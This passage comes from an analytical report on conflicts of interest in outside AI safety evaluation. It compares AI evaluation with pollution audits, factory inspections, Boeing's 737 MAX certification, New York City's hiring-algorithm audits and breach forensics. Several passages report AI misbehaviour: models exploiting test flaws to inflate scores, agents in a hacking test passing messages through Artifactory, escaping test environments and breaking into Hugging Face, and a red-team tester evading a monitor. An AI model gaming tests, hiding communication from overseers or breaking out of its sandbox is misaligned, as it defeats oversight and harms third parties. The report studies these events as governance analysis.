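METR has ties to several developers, which makes it less obvious which way it would lean. If its staff were closest to Anthropic's, they might give Anthropic more benefit of the doubt than OpenAI or Google, which would matter most in a report comparing the companies. The staff's concern about catastrophic risk might also make them too quick to see danger in any company's model. Some critics treat METR as part of the industry and others consider it alarmist, and the same social circle could plausibly produce both of these opposite biases.

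Donors also influence which risks get attention. METR's mission concerns catastrophic mistakes and loss of control over AI, and donors fund it to work on those problems. A donor who cared more about discrimination or voter manipulation would probably fund another organization. This isn't improper, but it means that foundations and wealthy individuals, rather than developers, make some of the judgements about which harms matter. If the same donors support several evaluators, a developer could hire all of those evaluators and still miss a risk the donors didn't care about.

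Evaluators and developers also compete for the same small group of experts. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading developers, because judging the companies' safety arguments requires current knowledge of how they train their models. Donors must therefore pay enough to keep these people from leaving. The staff know that the companies they criticise are their most likely alternative employers.

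Philanthropy may not provide enough money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-level access to a six-person team from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Refusing developers' money makes METR more independent but limits how many people it can send.

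### Evidence that a tie has changed a finding

The clearest evidence concerns access. METR and Redwood Research were unusually candid in admitting that worry about deterring developers influenced their Hugging Face report, even though METR took no payment for the investigation. The need for good relations therefore affected what readers saw. The admission doesn't show that the investigators reversed a conclusion, and they may have been right that a harsher report would have led to less outside scrutiny later.

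The best-known case involving money is about disclosure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that test a model's mathematical ability. It didn't reveal until 20 December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the work, so before then readers couldn't take the tie into account when they compared OpenAI's models with others. The disclosure led to accusations of impropriety, as *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported. The delay was a serious failing, but it is not evidence that the money changed a score. Epoch AI's *Support us* now stresses that the group doesn't lobby or promote a particular AI policy, which addresses political bias but not the kind of commercial tie at issue with FrontierMath.

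Nobody has shown publicly that a fee, free credits, a shareholding, other business or the movement of staff changed an AI safety finding, or that a developer picked an evaluator because it expected a lenient report. Some evidence suggests that evaluators will still criticise developers. Apollo, which generally charges for its work, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo's head of research publicly criticised OpenAI's terms while Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating. METR, which uses free tokens from Anthropic, published the weakness it found in Anthropic's monitoring software.

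These examples make it unlikely that evaluators just write what developers want. They are much weaker evidence against small biases, which would mostly affect close calls. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded tasks on which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. If reviewers with a tie to OpenAI had been slightly more lenient in doubtful cases, the estimate would have been somewhere in between, and nobody outside would have noticed.

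To detect such a bias, researchers would need to have evaluators with different ties to the developer judge the same evidence, as experimenters have done with auditors in other industries. AI evaluators usually test different things, with different access and at different times, so their reports are hard to compare. Anthropic could now make a better comparison possible, because Faculty, a business partner it pays, and METR, a nonprofit that refuses its money, both have a role inside the company. It could give them the same sample of transcripts, ask each to classify the doubtful cases without seeing the other's answers, and publish both sets of results. One disagreement might only reflect different methods, but if Faculty were consistently more lenient across many samples, its commercial ties would be much harder to dismiss as a cause.

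## What studies of outsourced compliance in other industries found

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers have compared auditors with different ties to the companies they judge. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, who visits three times to measure air and water pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now.

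That system's rules included respectable safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to work. The regulator still thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

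### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not pick another.
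- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

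Late in the second year the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories kept soot and dust from boilers within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was about 56%. Under the new rules they reported about 67%, when the true figure was about 62%. The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%.

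Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because it means that the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. It also means that an evaluator's good character is a weak safeguard if the client can reward a lenient report.

The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations, since accurate reports changed what factories did only where punishment was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a factory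 exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would keep winning business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised. Two years is also a short time, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

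In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now also require random assignment, and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a project they audit. But the rules leave audit fees to separate guidelines, and Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that they don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. Nobody has tested whether random assignment works without the other measures in the package. Duflo and colleagues thought it would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

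### Who pays, who comes back and who competes

Two larger studies used ordinary business records rather than experiments. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. All the inspections came from one large auditing company, which well-known brands use to check that their suppliers don't employ children, underpay staff or block fire exits. Every factory was inspected at least twice, so the researchers could compare inspections of the same factory under different circumstances.

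Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9, or 8% fewer, when the supplier or its agent paid. They also reported 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected that factory before. The researchers suggest that returning auditors recheck what they noticed last time and may come to see matters as the managers do.

These results don't show which count was more accurate, since nobody measured again as the engineers did in Gujarat. Suppliers that pay for an audit might also behave differently in the weeks beforehand. But the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that it didn't base that decision on a supplier's record, so the comparison is fairer than it might look.

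The finding on returning auditors complicates OpenAI's argument that long relationships with testers help the field to keep up. Short and colleagues found that auditors with more training reported more violations, as did those with more years in the job, up to a point. Auditing experience therefore seems to help, even though familiarity with one client seems to hurt. An AI evaluator could keep its experienced staff but move them between developers, which could preserve much of the benefit of experience without that familiarity.

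Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied competition between evaluators. New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions tested by licensed garages, at a price the state fixes. The researchers used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each new rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

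Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency:

- Garages that tested only their own company's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but not in newer ones.
- It was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.
- Garages in their first year, which badly needed customers, responded most strongly to nearby rivals.

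The garages had little to gain from the test itself, which cost $11 or $27 depending on the area. They wanted the repair work, which came to more than $2,000 a year for some cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. Their main financial incentive therefore came from business other than testing. The same may be true of Accenture, which sells services built on the Claude models its subsidiary evaluates.

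Competition among garages was good for their customers, the drivers, who wanted their cars to pass, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in choosing the garage. The same is true of AI evaluation if developers are the customers, so having more evaluators will not by itself produce stricter reports. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where bond ratings became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market.

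The biases in these two studies are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. A likely reason is that Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where some buyers expected a false report, whereas the factory inspectors worked for an international company with a reputation to protect. Today's AI evaluators are more like the inspectors, so their results are more likely to be skewed by a few per cent than invented.

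### Honest audits that miss the danger

An audit can also fail even when the auditor reports the findings honestly. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's paperwork instead of the activity they are supposed to check. Auditors can seldom watch the whole activity, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors look for.

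British universities were one of Power's cases. In the 1990s the Higher Education Quality Council sent auditors to see how each university maintained the quality of its teaching. They looked at the procedures for approving courses, collecting students' opinions and acting on complaints. A university with orderly committees and complete files could do well in such an audit even if its lectures were poor. The audits also gave lecturers more forms to fill in.

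Short and colleagues describe a 2012 fire at a factory in Pakistan that killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions, so buyers had assurance of compliance with rules the factory was breaking when the fire started. Short and colleagues do not explain whether the auditors relied on documents, overlooked the exits or saw them unlocked for the day.

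The AI equivalent of the universities' files would be a company's policy for monitoring its agents. An evaluator could confirm that the policy exists, that the right people signed it and that staff completed their training. The METR researcher who played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic ran a more informative test, and managed to get past the monitoring software. Power's argument gives a reason to expect more document review as evaluation becomes routine, because it is cheaper than such tests, easier to standardise and less likely to embarrass the client.

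The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a further step, in which companies' own compliance routines come to define what people think the law requires. Her main example is job discrimination in the United States, which the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned without explaining in detail what employers had to do. Personnel managers began to recommend internal complaint procedures, partly as a defence against lawsuits, before there was much evidence that courts would accept that defence. As the procedures spread, judges came to see them as a mark of a responsible employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that, in some harassment cases, an employer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure available.

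Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that courts often accepted employers' anti-discrimination procedures without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Some of the procedures surely helped. But in her account, companies designed the standard that courts later adopted, so an employer could meet it while its staff still faced discrimination.

AI developers are in a similar position to employers in the 1960s. They have set their own thresholds and terms of evaluation before any legal standard has been settled. If a court later has to decide what a careful developer would have done, these practices will be the obvious place to look. That could be reasonable where a practice has proved effective, but a practice can also become standard because it suited the companies that started it.

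### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how a safety judgement can move from a public authority to a company while the authority keeps its legal power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it has long lacked the staff to check each part of a design. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check the design against federal rules on its behalf. These engineers once reported directly to the FAA, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed them.

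The MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Each activation could originally move the tail surface that controls the nose by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during development. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and respond within about four seconds.

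Engineers could test part of that assumption by measuring how fast pilots react. But someone also had to decide how much evidence was enough, and whether to design for an average crew or a slow one, when a mistake could kill everyone on board. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

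The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the flight-control software MCAS activated in error, and 346 people died. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA still made the formal decision, but by then the judgement about how pilots would respond was hard to find in an assessment that others had prepared.

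Employee-like access makes an evaluator better informed, but it can't make up for a lack of independence. Boeing's authorised engineers had the kind of access AI evaluators are now asking for, but their careers depended on the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

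Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but changed its limits. The FAA now has to approve the individual engineers who act for it, and to review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on critical safety features. The second change is a good model for AI because it keeps one kind of judgement with the public authority without making the authority repeat all the engineering.

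AI evaluation differs from aircraft certification, where the FAA held the legal power and delegated part of the work to Boeing. For most AI releases, no public body has had a comparable power to delegate, so a developer that ignores its evaluators isn't overriding a regulator's representative.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has tried to require audits of AI by law. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. Employers who use such software must have it audited every year, publish the results and tell candidates they use it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

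The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so neither the auditor nor the city has to judge how much inequality is acceptable. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool unless someone successfully challenges it under ordinary discrimination law.

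For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. An outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is hiding a biased tool, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

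Some reports may be missing because employers changed their practices. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. That would have helped applicants only if the human recruiters who took over were fairer than the tools.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the new system. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and they disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law's main terms were vague, auditors, vendors and employers worked out for themselves what it meant in practice. Edelman described a similar process, but this one took months instead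 of decades.

A later state review supported the researchers' doubts. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

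The department agreed to adopt most of the review's 13 recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Still, the first two years suggest that a legal duty to hire evaluators is not enough. Someone other than the company also has to decide whether the duty applies to it and look for reports that never appear.

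### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Gujarat reform relied on repeat measurements. If an auditor reported too little soot, an engineer could catch the error by measuring the same chimney again. The most important risks from AI often can't be checked this way, because they concern events that have never happened.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. Suppose one evaluator thinks that a developer's practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

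0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if the first is right, and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% if the second is right.

If two evaluators' estimates of a rare risk differ tenfold, and someone initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, ten years without an incident would raise the probability that the more optimistic one is right to only about 52%. An evaluator who understated the risk tenfold would probably keep a good reputation for those ten years. Reputation is one of the main restraints on an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates, and it is weakest when the harm is rare.

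However, much of the work behind an AI evaluator's final judgement can be repeated.

| What the evaluator reports | Whether someone could check it again |
|---|---|
| A model's score on a set of tasks | Yes, with the same version of the model, the same tools and the same budget |
| How many doubtful transcripts count as misbehaviour | Partly; a second reviewer can classify them without seeing the first answers, but may make the same mistakes |
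| Whether a company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model | Yes for attacks that testers stage, but not for attacks nobody has thought of |
| The probability of a catastrophe | Not in time to be useful |
| Whether that probability is acceptable | No, because this is a value judgement |

Repeat checks could therefore work for the first three rows. Another method might suit AI better than factories. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Adding pollution to a river for such a test would be difficult, but a developer or a government institute could slip transcripts of staged sabotage into the records that an evaluator reads. If the evaluator missed most of them, its reports of finding nothing would deserve less trust.

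Paying for accuracy would be riskier in AI. In Gujarat, the bonus covered most of what the auditors were there to measure, but in AI it could cover only the results that somebody can check. Evaluators would then have a reason to spend their time on those and neglect the harder question of what the results mean. The universities Power describes had much the same incentive to keep their files in order.

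Random assignment would also work less well for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing roughly the same job, and each visit took about a day. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and their work takes much longer. A lottery might send a biology group to study scheming. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem for complex work such as financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for several years at a time. In AI, an outside body could choose from the few groups qualified for a particular task. This would give up the protection of random selection, but the developer still couldn't pick the most agreeable candidate.

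Taking the choice and payment of the evaluator away from the company is the Gujarat reform that depends least on a second measurement. It is also most valuable where no second measurement is possible, because a lenient judgement about a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for years. But in the experiment that supports it, engineers were also checking the auditors' work, and nobody knows how honest the auditors would have been without those checks.

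## How forensic firms and lawyers divide the work after a security incident

Outside investigators of a security breach can check more than outsiders who estimate the risk of a catastrophe, because the breach has happened and usually left records. But the breached company normally chooses the investigators, and its lawyers often decide what the investigators write down. In 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations by CrowdStrike, a large security company (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023).

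### An ordinary response

The American bank Capital One followed a fairly typical sequence in 2019, after an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the breach. Four days later, the bank, Debevoise and the forensic firm Mandiant signed an agreement that Mandiant would investigate at Debevoise's direction. In September, Mandiant sent Debevoise a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed, and recommended repairs. Debevoise then shared it with the bank.

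Each step in such a response involves judgement as well as technical work.

| Step | What happens | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or a person notices something odd | Is it serious enough to act on? |
| Containment | Staff or an incident responder cut off the intruder | How much ordinary work is worth interrupting? |
| Hiring counsel | The company asks lawyers about its duties and likely claims | Which parts of the response should lawyers direct? |
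| Hiring a forensic firm | The company, its lawyers or both sign a contract | Which events belong to the incident? |
| Reconstruction | Investigators work out from logs and files what the intruder did | How much evidence is enough to rule something out? |
| Notification | The company tells affected people, other companies and authorities | Who must know, how soon and in how much detail? |
| Repair | Staff close holes, replace passwords and rebuild systems | Which weaknesses are worth the cost of fixing? |
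| Final report | The forensic firm or the company explains the event | What caused it, and what can the report leave out? |

The steps often overlap. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, two days after the alert that led to the discovery, and published a full account five weeks later.

### Judgements in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records a judgement about severity that looks poor in hindsight. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a search for open network connections inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test. The agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a program meant to supply them with software packages, and using it to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents'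 activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI also had to decide what counted as one incident, and it chose the chain of events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face. That excludes the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure and an episode on 26 May in which agents used exposed passwords to set up a web proxy on Hugging Face. This boundary is reasonable for explaining one break-in, but someone who asked how often OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments would include these events and date the problem from May rather than July. OpenAI's report describes the excluded events, so readers can draw a different boundary.

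OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first disclosure. Within two days, Combs (2026) asked in a headline, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* A week after the disclosure, the company said it had found nothing else as severe or as large. Agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services, but Hugging Face was the only platform they had compromised. OpenAI's ranking makes sense if severity depends on how much of a company's system the intruder controls, but the owners of those accounts might judge severity differently.

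American state laws require companies to disclose only limited information about a breach, so companies have many choices about whom to tell. Hugging Face informed law enforcement and promised to contact any partners or customers whose data the intruder had reached. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the maker of Artifactory, and said it would notify the owners of other affected services. Its technical report calls one of these services only "Organization 1", so users of that service can't tell from the report that agents had been using it.

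The cause is the hardest of these judgements. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The security research company IANS emphasised a third failure, incident response, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). All three explanations can be true, because tighter network controls, a model less willing to break rules, or a decision to stop the test in June might each have prevented the break-in. Calling one of them *the* cause implies a view about who should have prevented it, and may determine which team has to change.

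### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

In American law, two protections can keep a forensic firm's work out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and can extend to experts whom the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company's lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company can't withhold a server log just because it showed the log to its lawyer, though it may be able to withhold an expert's analysis of it.

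A forensic report usually serves both legal and practical purposes. Lawyers need to know what the intruder took so that they can advise on notification, and engineers need much the same information to repair the network. Courts therefore ask which purpose mattered more, looking at who hired, directed and paid the forensic firm, what the contract covered, and who read the report.

Capital One's customers sued the bank and asked for Mandiant's report. The bank claimed work-product protection and lost. In June 2020 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One*, upheld an order to hand the report over. The court asked two questions:

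- Was a lawsuit a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work? It clearly was.
- Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit? Capital One had to show that it would not, and failed.

Mandiant had been working for the bank under contract since 2015. A January 2019 work order already covered the same services as the agreement the bank signed with Debevoise after the breach. The bank had classed its payments under that order as a "business critical" expense. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant also received the report, and the court took this as further evidence that the bank needed the report for business reasons.

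Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies either to stop keeping a responder on contract or to hire an unfamiliar one after each breach. The judge replied that they could instead use separate firms, contracts or teams for the legal work. Following that advice doesn't always keep a report protected. In the later Clark Hill case, a court ordered a company to produce a forensic report even though outside lawyers had directed the consultant under an agreement made after the breach (Alston & Bird, 2021). In 2017, however, a California court protected a Mandiant report for the credit agency Experian, partly because Mandiant's earlier work for Experian was separate. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) acknowledges that courts have increasingly weakened the protection, but advises that companies still improve their odds of keeping it if outside lawyers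 hire the forensic firm for work unlike its routine services.

### How privilege changes what investigators write

To study how lawyers and forensic firms respond to this uncertainty, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, mostly with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check. The researchers acknowledge that interviews like these can't establish how common a practice is. Such interviews are better evidence of how a practice works and why people adopt it.

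None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a forensic firm to write a final report, and about half normally told the firm not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, but that fewer than 25% now did.

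When forensic firms do write reports, lawyers usually help to draft them. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers also often keep recommendations out. If a report recommends nine repairs and the client makes only three, a victim of a second breach could argue that one of the other six would have prevented it.

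This caution about putting findings in writing can make repairs harder. Some lawyers thought it was enough to explain recommendations aloud, but one investigator said nobody would read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a written report, technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements, and employees who join later can't learn what went wrong. Insurers often pay much of the cost of a response but almost never receive the forensic firm's written findings.

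Lawyers also influence the choice of forensic firm. The breached company may never need an investigator again, whereas a specialist law firm can send an investigator new cases every week. One investigator described the lawyer as the most important client, and others were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers had not requested. The same dependence on repeat business can bias an AI evaluator, but a forensic firm depends on the law firm rather than on the company it investigates.

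Lawyers in the study were also less likely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor. Written reports can therefore understate how often poor security causes breaches. Suppose that poor security caused 100 of 200 breaches, and that lawyers ask for reports on 5% of those and 30% of the others. Only 5 of the 35 reports, or about 14%, would then involve poor security, even though it caused half of the breaches.

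### The case for privilege

Confidentiality has benefits, especially early in an investigation. In one case from the interviews, a chief executive decided that the intruder had got in through the IT director's computer. The intruder had compromised that computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach had begun earlier. If an investigator had put the first theory in an email, customers' lawyers might have quoted it in court after everyone knew it was wrong. Engineers may also be more willing to admit mistakes if they don't expect to see their words in a lawsuit.

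JD Supra's *The Destruction of Privilege* argues that an experienced lawyer helps a company meet its legal obligations, protect important relationships and limit its losses, and it criticises lawyers who have sold their services mainly as a way to hide an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* gives a more self-interested reason for involving lawyers. Documents a company has to hand over can make it harder to settle with regulators or private plaintiffs on favourable terms. This is a good reason for the company to want privilege, but people harmed by the breach might reasonably want those documents disclosed.

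The case for confidentiality is strongest for legal advice and early theories, and much weaker for settled findings about what happened, which other companies could use to protect themselves. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so companies often give up a useful report for legal protection they turn out not to need.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect a company's response to a breach whether or not lawyers directed it, and in return require the company to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frankly without depriving victims and regulators of the facts. Someone would still have to decide what companies must disclose. A list designed for ordinary breaches would probably cover stolen data and failed defences but leave out an AI agent's reasoning or training.

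### Forensic firms at AI companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both said that they used outside forensic help in 2026.

| Incident | Outside help | Stated task or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's response | CrowdStrike | Check OpenAI's key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures |
| Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face's response | Forensic specialists it did not name in its first disclosure | Investigate the breach and review security policies and procedures |
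| TanStack attack on OpenAI | An outside forensics and incident response firm | Found that the intrusion was limited to two employees' devices and the credentials and certificates taken from them |

OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts OpenAI retained "to assist counsel". Companies commonly use this arrangement so that they can claim privilege, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has done so. Despite the lawyers' involvement, OpenAI published a detailed and sometimes embarrassing account, which includes the decision not to stop the test in June.

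In July, OpenAI said CrowdStrike's task was to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in the two networks and how they had affected others. This resembles a methodology review of an AI evaluation. The technical report is OpenAI's own account, and its narrative of the break-in doesn't separate what CrowdStrike confirmed from what OpenAI found by itself. Readers can't tell whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any of it.

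Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows how much of an attack a victim can reconstruct without knowing who the intruder is. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and map which credentials the intruder had touched. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers.

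The TanStack case was a more conventional breach, in which attackers tampered with software components that other companies rely on. OpenAI said it had hired an outside firm, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reported the firm's finding on how far the intrusion had spread. A forensic firm is well suited to that question, because the intruders were outsiders and OpenAI mainly needed to know what they had reached.

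After a breach, a developer could help readers a good deal by naming any forensic firm it used, describing the firm's task, and saying whether the firm reached its conclusions independently.

### The WilmerHale review

Law firms sometimes investigate how people behaved, which can involve larger value judgements than tracing an intruder. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned days later, a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose WilmerHale to review what had happened. OpenAI (2023) said the two directors had first interviewed several leading law firms. Taylor chaired the new board that took office when Altman returned, so the review was not independent of the people who would have to act on it.

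WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's announcement of March 2024. The firm concluded that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, according to the published summary. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that WilmerHale also found that the board had acted in good faith, and that its concerns had not been about product safety, security or the company's finances. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, adds that the previous board had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company.

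The review's most important conclusion was a normative judgement. It found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. A board may be entitled to dismiss someone without being obliged to, so the two findings are consistent, but they don't settle whether dismissing him was wise. The new board answered that question itself, declaring that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the right leaders.

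OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's investigation rather than the report itself. Outsiders could not examine the evidence about Altman's conduct or see what standard WilmerHale used to decide that his conduct did not require his removal. They also could not tell how much the board's confidence in Altman depended on WilmerHale's findings and how much on its own view of what the company needed. The review may have been careful and fair, but outsiders had to rely on the law firm's reputation and on a summary from the company under review.

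### Why an account of an intrusion may not explain a model

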